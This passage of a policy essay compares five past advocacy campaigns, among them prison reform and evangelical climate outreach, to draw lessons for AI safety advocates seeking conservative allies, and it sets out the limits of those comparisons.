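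Evangelicals may still be effective messengers on climate despite this failure, since similar speakers later shifted some Republicans' beliefs in the advertising experiment in Missouri and Georgia. A group in Georgia also succeeded by starting with more practical help. It offered Southern Baptist churches energy audits, taught their members to cut their own bills, and then gave them a phone number to call about three proposed coal plants. The developers dropped two of the plants, partly because of those calls.

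### What separated success from failure

| Campaign | New advocates' own reasons | Main demand | Most powerful opponents | What the founders kept or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS funding | White wanted to go to school | Money for care | Helms and a few allies | Won care for all patients, but the stigma remained |
| Medical cannabis | Treating their own or their children's illness | Medical use, later CBD oil | Federal drug officials | Kept the aim of full legalisation and won it in many states |
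| Prison reform | Faith, cost, distrust of government | Alternatives to new prisons | Prosecutors and police | Slowed prison growth, lost the money for poor neighbourhoods |
| Nuclear freeze | Medical and religious duty | A joint halt with the Soviet Union | The president | No freeze, and a disputed influence on later treaties |
| Evangelical climate outreach | Care for creation, weakly held by most signatories | Federal limits on emissions | Energy companies and the Christian Right | Lost the bill and many conservative allies |

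Movements needed advocates who had their own reasons for supporting the cause, but having them wasn't enough to win. Colson kept working on prisons for decades when it brought him no political benefit, while most of the climate signatories backed down when they were first attacked. But the physicians and churches behind the nuclear freeze were as sincere as Colson, and they lost.

A specific demand helped only when the people who heard it could grant it. Texas legislators could fund drug treatment without another state's agreement, and Utah could legalise an oil. Forsberg's demand was just as specific, but two hostile governments had to agree to it.

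Ties to the founders did less damage than the attacks on AI safety groups might suggest. Liberal and centrist foundations paid for conservative advocacy on prisons, and environmental foundations paid for evangelical advocacy on climate, but only the second became a scandal. The prison advocates, Nolan and Colson, had spent decades earning conservatives' trust before the foundations arrived, and no important Republican group wanted to destroy them. Advocates with neither advantage are vulnerable, as Humans First was when David Sacks attacked its origins on the night of its church meeting.

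The founders' aims survived best where the founders stayed organised after new allies joined. AIDS activists kept protesting after the CARE Act became law, and cannabis campaigners kept putting broader measures on the ballot. The Open Society Institute handed its prison programme to others, and its plan for poor neighbourhoods did not survive the change.

Dagan and Teles doubt that causes needing more regulation can copy the prison coalition, because conservatives could present fewer prisons as smaller government. Among AI campaigns, the defeat of the 2025 moratorium fits their argument best, because Republicans could defend the states against Washington. Conservatives would find it harder to defend compulsory federal testing of frontier models on those terms. But technology companies joined the Republican coalition much more recently than the oil industry did, and many conservatives already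 want them out.

### Limits of the comparisons

People remember these campaigns because they were large or successful. For every Ryan White there may have been several sympathetic messengers who changed nothing, and nobody has counted them. With five campaigns and at least as many possible explanations, it is easy to find a pattern that would not hold for a sixth. The contrast between prisons and climate depends heavily on one scholar, Teles, who co-wrote the main studies of both, and much of the evidence comes from interviews with people who already knew the outcome.

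The stigmas also differed. Everyone knew of gay men and drug users, and many Americans despised them, but hardly any voters have heard of EA. A new messenger therefore has less public prejudice to overcome. But EA's critics object to its donors' influence, and a messenger who takes money from those donors may confirm the complaint. White hardly faced this problem, because nobody suspected him of being a front for anyone.

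AI safety advocates can achieve more without Republican support than prison reformers could. States that Democrats fully controlled in 2016 held only about 344,000 of some two million prisoners, so reformers had to win over Republicans. California alone can regulate most of the leading American AI developers, and it has begun to do so.

AI safety advocates may have less time to build support than earlier movements had. Colson founded Prison Fellowship 31 years before Texas passed its reforms, and Bean and Teles expected evangelical organising on climate to take a decade or more to change votes in Congress. Geoffrey Hinton told senators in September 2026 that they had about a year to act on AI. If he is even roughly right, advocates can't wait for a new generation of trusted conservatives to grow up with the issue, and will have to work with people who are already trusted and have causes of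 their own.
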